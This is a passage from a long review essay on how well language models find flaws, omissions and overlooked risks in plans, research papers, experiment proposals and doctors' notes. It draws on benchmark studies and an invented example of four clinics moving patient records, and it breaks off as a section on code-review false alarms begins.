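Researchers sometimes leave specifics out of their prompts on purpose. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023 about six products, including hammers, window blinds and bath toys. They named the type of product rather than a specific product to allow for a wide range of failures. Product safety professionals thought ChatGPT was better at brainstorming failures than at other tasks, but found its guidance overly generic and occasionally outlandish.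 The broad prompts probably contributed to the generic guidance, since an expert asked about hammers in general would probably give fairly generic advice too.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models fill in what a user has left out. They compiled 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that each stated some requirements and omitted the rest, and counted a model as filling in an omitted requirement if at least 98% of its answers met it. On average the models filled in 41.1% of the omitted requirements, and o3-mini, the best of the three main models, filled in 44.7%.

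The models guessed 70.7% of the requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional ones, which apply only in certain circumstances. A reminder about visas, for example, matters only if the traveller is going abroad. Many local risks in a plan are also conditional, such as the receptionist's spreadsheet, which matters only because the old system stopped sending reminders. The study probably overstates the models' ability in one respect, because GPT-4o helped draw up the requirements and would tend to propose ones that models can easily guess, rather than local details like the spreadsheet.

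These models are old now, and newer ones probably guess better, but guessing cannot replace a fact that is in neither the prompt nor the training data. The Zagreb lists were more specific largely because the models had hundreds of pages about the site, and even then the experts found that the lists lacked the context that a specification leaves out.

### Should the model ask questions first?

The obvious remedy is for the model to question the planner before writing the list, but models may not do this unless told to. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave four open models planning puzzles in which a user had unstated goals, and told the models to name all of the user's goals. None asked a question, though the prompts did call for an immediate answer. When told to ask questions first, the models did much better on some kinds of puzzle, but not on all.

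In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) argue that a model lacks both facts about the user's life and a list of the kinds of facts it lacks. When a user brings it a job offer, its questions may cover salary and commuting but never a sick parent. To test this, they wrote 30 requests for advice, invented 10 people, and noted which personal facts could change a good answer to each request. They used GPT-5.2 to judge how many relevant unknowns each reply mentioned.

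With no special instructions, five models mentioned between 1.75 and 2.55 unknowns per reply on average. Litvak and Liu then gave the models a form with six headings, such as health, deadlines and past attempts, each marked as unknown, and the averages rose to between 3.53 and 5.80. When given a short summary of the person instead, every model mentioned fewer unknowns than it had with no information. Some decrease is natural, because the summary fills some gaps. But in a further test with Claude Sonnet 4, the form still produced more relevant unknowns than the summary when both contained the same facts for every heading. A planner who pastes in a few documents may therefore get fewer questions about what the documents leave out.

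Answering the model's questions improved its advice only when the questions were good. The researchers answered Claude Sonnet 4's questions from the invented person's profile and had it advise again. With the form, the usefulness of its advice rose from 3.24 to 3.51 on a five-point scale. Without the form, it fell from 3.22 to 3.12. These changes are modest, and another model did the scoring.

A similar form for the clinics might have headings for records that staff keep outside the system, data that arrives during the changeover, and outside organisations that send or receive records. Litvak and Liu tested personal advice, so we can only guess how useful such a form would be for project plans. Like any checklist, the form also depends on somebody thinking of the headings.

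A more basic difference from a real plan is that whoever answered the questions in these two experiments already had the answers. Sikes and Sreedharan used another model that had been told the user's goals, and Litvak and Liu used a complete profile. In a real plan, the most valuable questions for finding unknown unknowns may be the ones the planner cannot answer herself. The clinics' manager, for example, does not know about the spreadsheet. If the model asks about private patient lists and she replies "not that I know of", the model may not ask about them again, but she can still pass the question on to the receptionists.

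### Judging a list by reading it

In most of these comparisons, someone reads a list and rates it, seeing only the risks it includes. Suppose one reviewer gives the clinics thirty sensible warnings about training, backups and passwords, none of them among the manager's four unknown unknowns. A second reviewer writes only that the reception desk has a private spreadsheet of patients. A judge who does not know about the spreadsheet would call the first list thorough and the second thin. GPT-4 could have earned its high marks in Helsinki by finding risks that the experts missed, or by describing more fully the risks that everyone in the trade knows.

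A better comparison would have the planner write her own list first, then mark which of the model's warnings were new to her. Colleagues who know each part of the work would check whether those warnings were real. The planner would also mark a list from an experienced colleague in the same way. This would measure how many unknown unknowns each list revealed, which the robotics researchers could easily have counted. It would still miss any risk that appeared on nobody's list. To account for those risks, testers need planted flaws, hindsight or a statistical estimate.

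## How often do models find a flaw that was planted or later confirmed?

To measure a reviewer's recall, a tester has to know which flaws a document contains. One way is to plant a flaw herself. She inserts one defect into a sound document, gives it to a reviewer who does not know what she changed, and checks whether the reviewer finds it. After a few hundred documents, she knows what share of the planted flaws the reviewer catches.

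Suppose the clinics' plan says that on Sunday two nurses will compare a sample of records in the new system with the same records in the old one. A tester changes "the old one" to "the export file". The plan still reads well, but the nurses would no longer notice anything the export left out, because it would be missing from both the file and the new system. If a model warns only that the nurses will be tired, it has missed the planted flaw.

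That warning may still be true, because a document can have real flaws besides the planted one. Planted flaws are therefore better for measuring recall than precision. They also cover only the kinds of mistake that the tester can think of or her model can generate. Some researchers avoid this problem by using published papers whose authors later admitted an error.

### Experiment plans with one change

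Most of these tests use finished work. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) uses proposals for machine learning experiments, which makes it the closest to reviewing a plan before anyone carries it out. The researchers took experiments from papers that leading conferences had highlighted, and a model wrote each one up as a proposal. Opus 4.6 then devised a flaw and edited the proposal to introduce it. The median proposal was about 1,050 words, and the median edit changed 2% of the text, or about twenty words.

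The most common kind of edit, about a fifth of the total, changed a second factor along with the one under study, so nobody could tell which had caused the result. Other edits gave one method more tuning than its rival, or access to the test data. Automatic checks removed pairs in which the edit made no difference to the experiment or the wording gave away the altered version. The researchers also removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, which left 1,858.

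Each model read both versions of a proposal and chose the sounder one. It did this twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got credit only if it chose the original both times, so guessing would score 25%. Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, or 73.5% if the pairs it declined are counted as errors.

On 871 of the 1,858 pairs, Opus 4.6 chose the original when the two designs were shown in one order and the flawed version when they were swapped. When a model was right in only one order, it was often the order in which it read the original first. Another model read the explanations Opus 4.6 gave for its correct choices on those 871 pairs, and judged that 92% of them identified the planted flaw and why it mattered. So in most of these cases Opus 4.6 could recognise the flaw, but it still chose the flawed version when the order was reversed. Ebadian and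 colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

They also read the reasoning behind wrong choices. Models often noticed the relevant issue and then excused it. One preferred a design that leaked some of the answers, because the proposal disclosed the leak and the alternative left the procedure unspecified. Another took agreement with common practice as a sign of soundness. A third called excluding failures from a win rate a red flag, then praised the same exclusion when the order was reversed. A model might approve of checking the clinics' records against the export file because the step sounds precise and familiar. If so, adding detail to a plan could lead models to criticize it less without making it safer.

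Many of these errors disappeared when the researchers told the model what to look for. On 896 harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both did better when told that one design contained a deliberate flaw, and better still when told what kind of flaw it was. Giving them critical reviews of both designs, sorted by seriousness, also helped, even when the models weren't told there was a flaw.

Telling a model that something is wrong resembles a pre-mortem, so this is some evidence that pre-mortem wording could help. But in this case there was a flaw, and the model only had to decide which of two designs had it. A model told the same about a sound plan may invent a flaw. The clinics' manager also cannot name the kind of flaw she has failed to consider, although she could ask about several kinds in turn.

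### Without the sound version

A planner normally has only one version of her plan. To imitate this, Ebadian and colleagues took 1,000 of the pairs and had models rate each proposal separately, three times, from 0 to 100. A model was right about a pair if it gave the original the higher average score. Opus 5 was again the best, getting 68.8% of the pairs right.

This figure should be compared with the share of correct choices when each order counts separately, because guessing would score 50% on both. The 77.9% is not a fair comparison, because guessing would score only 25% on that measure. The two strongest models scored between 86% and 88% when each order counted separately. Every model did worse without the second version, by 4 to 19 points, and Opus 5 had one of the largest drops.

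Even 68.8% overstates how well models find flaws. A model was counted as right if it scored the sound design above the flawed one, even by 72 to 71, but a planner who saw only the 71 couldn't tell from it that the design was flawed. The model also did not have to say what was wrong.

Other features of the test make the models look worse than they are. People with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs and judged 166 of the flaws to be real and consequential. The sample included extra pairs that strong models had failed, and after correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 86% of all pairs are valid. In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewers agreed that the edit had changed the experiment but not that it had clearly made it worse. Only 66% of the pairs that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7 all failed were valid, so some of the models' apparent mistakes were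 probably reasonable judgements. Removing the easy pairs also lowered the scores.

Still, Ebadian and colleagues consider their figures optimistic for real reviewing, where several flaws may interact and nobody supplies a matching version without them. The test also cannot show whether a human reviewer would do better, because the people who checked the pairs saw the differences highlighted and knew that one version was altered.

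### Which proposal is better?

A plan can have no defects and still be a poor use of time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can make this broader judgement. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly and confidently preferred one proposal to the other, and the model has to predict that preference.

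Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, and no other model was clearly better than a coin toss. Other researchers agreed with the recorded preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

These results are weaker evidence about finding flaws than they may appear, because the answer counted as correct is a researcher's opinion. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 77% only after Baig and colleagues kept just the confident judgements with a large gap between the scores. When a model's answer differs from one of these preferences, the model may have detected something the researcher missed.

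The models did show one clear bias, towards proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, although their instructions said not to focus on this. Without the question, their accuracy on pairs written for the same prompt rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. Similarly, if a manager tells a model that the clinics must open at eight on Monday, it may review how well the plan meets that deadline when she wanted to know whether the deadline was safe.

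Two months later, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave almost the opposite impression. It tested models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model then proposed another, until they had used 40 hours on a powerful graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the models were compared with the best human attempt on each. A model that took 20 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40 was counted as twice as efficient. By this measure, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

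Opus 5 was tested on both tasks. It was close to chance at predicting the researchers' preferences but roughly level with the best human attempts on four of the research problems, at 1.12 times their efficiency. The contrast is therefore not explained by Opus 5.5 being newer than the models in the August test.

Both results can hold, partly because the two tests use different definitions of success. Baig and colleagues recorded what an expert preferred on paper, while Jaffe and Sherburn measured what happened when somebody ran the experiment. Experts' preferences may be poor predictors of what works.

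The other reason is that the model gets feedback in the second test. It loses a few hours on a bad idea, and the result shows that the idea was bad. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of this feedback by hiding the scores on four of the problems. The efficiency of Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant, and the comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores. But such drops would be expected if the models depend heavily on learning from results. The clinics will move their records only once, so a model reviewing the plan gets no such feedback unless the manager arranges a rehearsal.

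Feedback did not make the models careful about evidence. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much a result varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

### Errors in finished papers

A reviewer of a full research paper has more to search through and no second version to compare it with. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 insert errors into recent machine learning papers. Each error undermined one of the paper's main claims. They discarded errors that the inserting model could easily find again, which left 713 papers with one planted error each. The reviewing model could point to at most ten passages, starting with the most serious.

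GPT 5 did best of the five models from 2025. The ten passages it chose included the planted error in 39.1% of the papers, but its first choice was the error in only 9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 19.8% of the errors, partly because it usually stopped after about four passages. People checked 118 of the planted errors and judged 110 valid.

These models did much worse than those tested on experiment proposals, but they were older and had a harder task, so the difference can't be attributed to any one cause. They did have the advantage of being told to look for errors. Xi and colleagues cite Liu and Shah's 2023 study of 13 papers, in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked for a general review but did better when asked specifically for errors. A manager who asks a model what it thinks of her plan may therefore miss warnings that she would get by asking it to find flaws.

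*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on SPOT, a collection of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, 32 of which led to a retraction. OpenAI's o3 did best in May 2025. It found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its warnings matched a confirmed error. Over eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors again. When o3 had four attempts at each paper, it found 37.8% of the errors at least once.

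To get credit, a model had to identify both the error and its location, and any warning that did not match a confirmed error counted as false. Son and colleagues thought it unlikely that many of the unmatched warnings were correct, but some may have been. Results also varied widely by type of error. With four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures.

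*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's tool found 89.7% of a set of errors from SPOT, and lists o3's 21.1% in the same table. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them does not measure a year's improvement in recall. Google's tool was tested only on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers, which left out the duplicated figures and other errors that o3 had found hard. The strict grader was also replaced with one that accepts any logically equivalent description of the error, and a person checked its grades.

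A closer comparison is with the 62.6% of errors in equations and proofs that o3 found in four attempts, since Google's tool also makes many calls to a model. But those two results still come from different sets of papers and different graders. The 89.7% represents 26 of 29 errors, so three more misses would have lowered it to 79%. The errors have also been public since 2024 or 2025, so newer models may have seen some of the corrections in training.

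A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model inside the tool, is a more informative comparison. It found 55.2% of the same errors under the same grader. The tool first divides a paper into parts and gives the difficult ones more computing time. Separate reviewers then check each part, with the whole paper available for context, and a final step merges their reports and uses web searches to catch invented references. Given a single request, the model accepted one paper's false claim about a kind of mathematical space, while the tool constructed a counterexample. The clinics' manager could imitate the first step by asking about the export, the import, the checks and the opening separately, with the full plan attached each time.

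An earlier version of the tool also reviewed more than 4,700 papers that authors were about to submit to the STOC and ICML conferences. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35.4% said it had found a significant problem in their theoretical results, one that took more than an hour to fix. Among 124 STOC authors, whose papers are more mathematical, the figure was 11.6%. One described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months." Authors the tool had helped may have been more likely to answer, and the survey could not measure how many errors the tool missed. But these authors were about to submit their work and presumably did not know about the errors, so this is fairly direct evidence that a model can find serious problems its users have missed.

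### When the reviewer can run tests

A language model that could experiment on what it was reviewing had the highest recall in any of these tests. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used records from a large trial to train statistical models that predict death or disability after a stroke. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some treated a known danger sign as protective, and others predicted a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or treatment delay. Eight more had no planted flaw.

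In November 2026 they reported that GPT-6 Astra had audited all 32, three times each. It could invent patients and ask for their predicted risk, but it could not see how that risk was calculated. If the risk jumps between two patients who differ only by a year in age, something may be wrong at that age. An audit took a median of 16 minutes and 12 rounds of calculations.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. All three misses were on the same copy, which had the smallest of the reversed danger signs. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the planted flaw was the first problem on the list, compared with 9% for GPT 5 on research papers.

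The task was easier than it sounds because the flaws were large and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to report, though it did not say that anyone had planted one. Liu and Yang also wrote a short program to look for those three kinds, and it found all 24 flaws. They acknowledge that their study does not show what a language model finds when nobody has told it what kind of flaw to look for. That is the situation of a planner looking for unknown unknowns. The audits also produced many doubtful warnings. Of the warnings that could be checked, 60% failed a test specified in advance.

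### What a plan does not allow

A model reviewing the plan for the clinics' weekend can't test it the way GPT-6 Astra tested the stroke models. The plan doesn't show what would happen if the laboratory sent its results on Saturday night, because that depends on how the old inbox behaves. A reviewer can refute a false claim in a mathematical paper by reasoning from the text, but reasoning alone can't establish whether the import will finish by Saturday evening.

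The tests on documents avoid this difficulty by design. Ebadian and colleagues and Xi and colleagues kept only flaws that a reader could detect from the text provided, and Son and colleagues removed errors that needed outside data. This is fair to the models, but it excludes many of the risks that matter most in a plan. Such a test could include the rejected results if the manager supplied the contractor's notes and the laboratory's timetable, but it could not include the receptionist's spreadsheet, because no document mentions it. High recall on these tests therefore does not guarantee high recall on the clinics' four unknown unknowns.

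Judgements made before anyone has tried an idea are also less dependable. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a paper on how AI agents choose between directions in long tasks, cites research in which such judgements often flipped once someone had tried the ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn did find some ability to predict results when they asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the results of earlier ones. The error of the best predictions was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. But those models had earlier results from the same line of work, and there are none for a first attempt at moving four clinics' records.

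The manager can make parts of her plan testable before the weekend. She could import a copy of the data and have a model count the allergy warnings before and after the import, or close the inbox in a test system and then send a dummy laboratory result. For those parts, a model's chance of finding a problem may be closer to what Liu and Yang saw than to what Ebadian and colleagues saw. She still has to think of including the inbox in the rehearsal, which her plan doesn't mention. Most of the planted flaws in these studies were wrong statements written on the page, whereas the inbox is an omission, which is usually harder to notice.

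## Why is a missing item harder to find than a wrong one?

A wrong statement gives a reviewer something to check. If the clinics' plan is for the nurses to check the new records against the export file, a model can ask whether that is the right file. But the plan doesn't mention the laboratory's inbox, so nothing in it prompts a question about the inbox. The reviewer has to think of the inbox before noticing that it is missing.

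That would be hard for anyone. Language models, however, also have trouble noticing an omission when the missing text is in front of them.

### With the full text alongside

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, then asking which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. A simple program could find the missing lines perfectly by comparing the two versions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2% on F1 (precision and recall combined). Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning averaged 69.6% and GPT-4o 42.0%. On the code changes, no model scored above 40%.

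Three of the models did much better when the researchers inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset instead of deleting lines. They scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a line about wizards stands out in a code file, whereas the deleted lines were ordinary.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate each piece of a text to the others. A deleted line leaves no position for the model to attend to. They tested this by marking each place where a line had been deleted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score (without reasoning) rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. These gains fit their explanation but don't establish it, because the markers would also help a person see where to look.

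The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. This suggests they might struggle to notice a single forgotten step in a plan, though a plan is a different kind of text from those tested.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones probably do better, and a model that can run programs could compare the two files. But comparing files would not help the clinics' manager much, because she has no complete plan to check hers against.

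### Judging an item and thinking of it

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test in which models reviewed lists without having a complete version. Each model received a definition and a list of words supposed to fit it. Some lists were correct, some had two wrong words added, and some had two right words removed. The model had to say which words it would remove and which it would add. The main test used three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024.

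| Reviewer | Added wrong words caught | Removed right words found | Unsupported additions per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The largest model found more of the missing words, but it also proposed more than five unsupported words for each list that was already complete. Some of those words may have been right, because the dictionary that supplied the answers leaves out some synonyms.

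To remove that doubt, the researchers gave a newer model, GPT-5.1, a version in which every answer was certain. The model was given fifteen words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a list of the words said to satisfy the rule. To find an omission, it only had to check the fifteen words. It caught 94% of the wrong words and found 64% of the missing ones, but it also removed something from 64% of the correct lists and added something to 54% of them. Its detection rate therefore exceeded its false-alarm rate by 30 percentage points for wrong words but only 9 for missing ones, and the 9-point difference was not clearly above zero.

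This subtraction is somewhat harsh on GPT-5.1, because a hit required naming the missing word itself, whereas any addition to a correct list counted as a false alarm. GPT-5.1 found most of the missing words, but it added words to complete lists nearly as often as to incomplete ones, so a user can infer little from an addition about whether the original list was incomplete.

Chen and colleagues also explain why better judgement alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose the clinics' manager could consult an infallible expert who answers only questions of the form "Is this a real risk?" She could ask about the power cut, the slow import and everything else on her list, but the answers would be the same whether or not the laboratory's results were going to go missing. She would learn about that risk only if she thought to ask about it.

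A review that only challenges what is written can therefore remove false alarms from a risk list but cannot add a missing risk, so each round improves the list's precision but not its recall. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in 43,227 school test items for which a model had written and then reviewed the answer keys. The remaining errors included 316 omissions and 33 wrongly included answers. However, the ratio is only a rough indication, because the automated grader that sorted these errors confirmed just a quarter of its own fail verdicts on such questions when run again.

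### When reasoning helps

The same paper directly measured the gap between judging and listing. Given fifteen words and a rule, Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 0.77 when asked about each word in turn, and 0.48 when asked to list all the words that fit the rule. GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 and 0.67. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, its listing score rose to 0.98 and the gap practically disappeared. The gap also nearly disappeared for Claude Opus 4.8.

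With time to reason, a model can go through the words one by one and apply the rule to each. It can also write the rule as a short program and have a computer do the listing. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model did this almost perfectly.

When the models had to write tests for a piece of software, they had no compact rule to apply, and reasoning helped less reliably. It reduced the gap for Opus 4.8 from 0.27 to 0.10 but did not help GPT-5.1.

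A rule can generate a complete checklist for some parts of the plan, though not for everything that could go wrong over the clinics' weekend. For example, every field in the old system needs a place in the new one. The manager could ask a model to write a program that lists every field in the old database and checks whether its contents survive a trial import, rather than asking the model which fields are missing from the plan. The program would find the dropped allergy warnings even if nobody had thought about allergies. A similar program could list every outside organisation that has sent data to the old system in the past year, including the laboratory.

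### Facts missing from doctors' notes

The closest test to reviewing a real document comes from medicine. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, and a second model, the judge, may check the note against the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether these judges could detect omissions, which made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes in three audits they cite.

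For their study, which also appeared in August 2026, they planted one flaw in each of a set of sound notes. In 293 cases they removed a fact that the transcript established, such as an allergy to an antibiotic. In another 202 they added or altered something. They then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below its sound version, counting a tie as half, so that guessing would score 0.5.

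Eight judge designs, all using the same GPT-family model, scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Two of the designs showed much the same gap when repeated with a Gemini model.

In practice, a judge sees one note, with no complete version beside it. Some designs scored each note out of ten, and the best of these flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. Others answered yes or no, and when told to check for completeness as well as accuracy, they flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission but also 32% of the complete ones. The extra instruction mainly made them flag more notes of both kinds. A planner who adds "and tell me what is missing" to her request may get much the same effect.

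Asking the judge eight times and combining the answers made little difference. A program repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions and kept the versions that scored best, but the gains disappeared on new notes. The researchers' company already used a judge whose instructions said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line did not help. Adding an explicit instruction to report omissions helped a little, raising detection from 13% to 26% without increasing false alarms, though the judge was already flagging 12% of complete notes.

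Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted factual errors. But this was a different task, and the rates were similar because the physicians missed most errors of both kinds.

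### List first, then check

Replacing the question "Is anything missing?" with many smaller ones did help. Fox and colleagues had a model read the transcript, without the note, and list the important facts, about 39 per consultation. Another step removed weak or duplicate facts and graded the rest by importance. The model then checked the facts against the note and gave a separate verdict on each, and a program flagged the note if any critical fact was absent. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and flagged 2.7% of the complete ones.

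A cheaper version put the whole procedure into one request and let the model reason. It caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, at about a tenth of the cost. However, it returned only a score and did not name the missing fact. Among notes that had lost a critical fact, the two versions caught 40% and 59%.

These are large improvements on 8.3%, although even the better version missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission.

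Separate verdicts on each fact appear to matter more than the list of facts itself. On a smaller set of notes, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 at telling notes with an omission from complete ones. Adding the list to its instructions, while still asking for one overall score, raised this to 0.63. Letting the ordinary judge reason at length raised it to 0.67, and doing both raised it to 0.70. With a separate verdict on each fact, the score was 0.79.

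An omission is hard to detect from an overall score because one missing fact among nearly forty barely changes the score. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%.

One objection is that the researchers built their test by listing facts from transcripts, which gives an unfair advantage to a method that does the same. They reply that a separate version, with its own instructions and a different model making the list, ranked the notes about equally well. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the method and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician, who wasn't told which had reached which verdict, agreed with the list-based method on all ten. This is only moderately reassuring, because the physician is one of the paper's authors and the company sells evaluation tools.

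The method rarely detects that a fact is missing from its proper place if the note restates it elsewhere. The cheaper version caught 4 of 57 such cases and the full version caught none. The clinics' plan could have the same problem if it mentions allergy warnings in a paragraph about staff training but leaves them out of Sunday's checks. A model that searches only for a mention of the warnings would miss the omission.

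The full version was also poor at detecting invented or altered facts (0.66, against up to 0.94 for an ordinary judge), because checking that expected content is present does not reveal content that should not be there. A planner therefore needs an ordinary review as well.

Real notes were harder too. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, with the settings unchanged, the full version flagged 22% of the notes that an earlier check had passed, and the cheaper version flagged 44%. Some of those notes may have contained omissions that the earlier check missed, so the true false-alarm rates could be lower.

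### An audit with a fixed list

*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) seems at first to show the same gap between detecting flawed and missing content. The researchers built a program that uses GPT-4o to review studies of whether a policy worked. For each of eleven topics, such as whether another policy began at the same time, the program searches the study for relevant passages and asks the model whether the evidence is adequate. To test the program, the researchers wrote a short, sound study and made 33 flawed versions of it. Over three runs, the program caught 86% to 91% of the versions with a flawed passage, but only 45% of the eleven versions with a deleted section.

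In all six misses, the search found no relevant passage, so the program recorded "unknown" and never prompted the model for a verdict. When the researchers skipped the search and told the model that there was no evidence on the topic, it flagged all eleven omissions. The 45% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o overlooks omissions. The result fits better with the case for a fixed list, since the topic was already on the list and the model only had to judge whether the evidence for it was adequate.

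The program would have caught the six omissions if it had treated an empty search as a warning. But it would also have raised false warnings on real papers, where a search can miss evidence that is there. In a trial on five economics papers, the program found nothing relevant in 22 cases, and in 19 of them two human readers had both found evidence. If a model flags the laboratory as missing from her plan, the clinics' manager should check the plan herself before rewriting it.

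### The method applied to the clinics

The manager can try the method on her own plan. She first asks the model what a plan for moving patient records must provide for, without showing it her plan, so that the list does not simply follow her headings. She attaches the new system's manual, the contractor's notes, the laboratory's timetable, any standards that apply to such moves, and reports from other clinics that have changed systems. She asks for specific requirements, each with its source. "Data quality" is too vague to check, but she can check whether her plan provides for "Allergy warnings typed as free text appear in the new system" (manual, p. 212).

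Suppose the model returns forty requirements. The manager and a nurse delete duplicates and anything irrelevant to the clinics, then mark each remaining requirement that could harm a patient if unmet. They do this before checking the plan, so they are not tempted to call a requirement unimportant because the plan leaves it out.

Then she gives the model the plan and has it check the requirements one at a time. It labels each one as covered fully, partly or not at all, and quotes any sentence that covers it. She also has it check whether that sentence is in the part of the plan where somebody would act on it, since the allergy warnings might appear only under staff training.

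Suppose the plan covers 37 of the forty and omits the allergy warnings, the test results that arrive while the old inbox is closed, and any records that staff keep outside the system. Its score of more than 92% makes it look nearly finished, but the manager should ignore the score and act on each omission separately. She can add allergy warnings to Sunday's checks and ask the laboratory to hold Saturday's results until Monday. To find the records kept outside the system, she has to ask the receptionists, who can tell her about the spreadsheet.

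In this invented case, the method led her to three of her four unknown unknowns. It missed the fault in the merger of patient numbers, which no document mentions.

### Where a plan's list comes from

The method can find only what is on the list. If the list includes a share *c* of the risks a plan leaves out, and the check catches a share *d* of those, the method finds *c* × *d* of the omitted risks. If three of the manager's four omitted risks are on the list, she finds 75% of the four with a perfect check. With a check that catches only two-thirds of the listed risks, she finds 50% on average.

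In the study of doctors' notes, *c* was close to 1 because the transcript contained everything that belonged on the list. On consultations that the researchers wrote themselves, their procedure for listing facts recovered 646 of the 650 facts that humans had written down. The low detection rates therefore came mostly from the later steps.

A plan has no transcript to check against, so the list of what it should contain has to come from standards, past incidents and similar projects, or from what a model learned about them in training. A model's list can leave out a lot. When Chen and colleagues had the Qwen2.5 models list acceptable answers ten times, with settings that encouraged variety, the ten lists together contained at most 55% of the answers in the reference set. Newer models would probably list more, but nobody has a reference set for the risks of a weekend like the clinics'.

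Written sources are also selective. An incident report exists only if somebody noticed the failure, traced its cause and wrote it down. A clinic that lost a few test results during a similar move may never have found out.

A risk that appears in none of these sources will usually be missing from the list, however carefully the model checks the plan against that list. Statistical methods can sometimes estimate how many risks remain unlisted, but they can't identify them. The manager still needs a rehearsal to find the fault in the merged patient numbers.

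## How many of the warnings are false alarms?

Somebody has to check every warning a model gives. In the clinics' example, 12 of the model's 20 warnings (60%) were false alarms, but that figure depends on what counts as a false alarm.

Suppose three of the twelve warnings are wrong about the plan, such as one that nobody will check the records on Sunday. Two are irrelevant because they concern overnight patients, and the clinics have none. Three concern problems the clinics have already dealt with, such as the need for a data licence, which they hold. The other four are true but trivial, such as a warning that printed letters will have a slightly different heading.

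If only wrong statements count as false alarms, the rate is three in twenty, or 15%. Including irrelevant warnings and warnings about solved problems raises it to 40%, and including trivial ones raises it to 60%. The six warnings that repeat the manager's own list are not false alarms, because they describe real problems that the plan still has. But if she wants only unknown unknowns, she might discard those too, which would make 90% of the model's output useless to her.

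As with the power cut, a warning isn't necessarily a false alarm if the risk never occurs. If a model gives the import a 20% chance of running late, the import should finish on time in four cases out of five. The warning may also have led the manager to prevent the problem. If the laboratory holds Saturday's results until Monday at her request, no results go missing, and somebody who looks only at the outcome might wrongly conclude the warning was unnecessary.

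### What programmers accept and dismiss

The best field data on false alarms come from code review, where people, and now AI tools, comment on a proposed change to a program before it takes effect. On public projects, anyone can see how the programmers respond to those comments.

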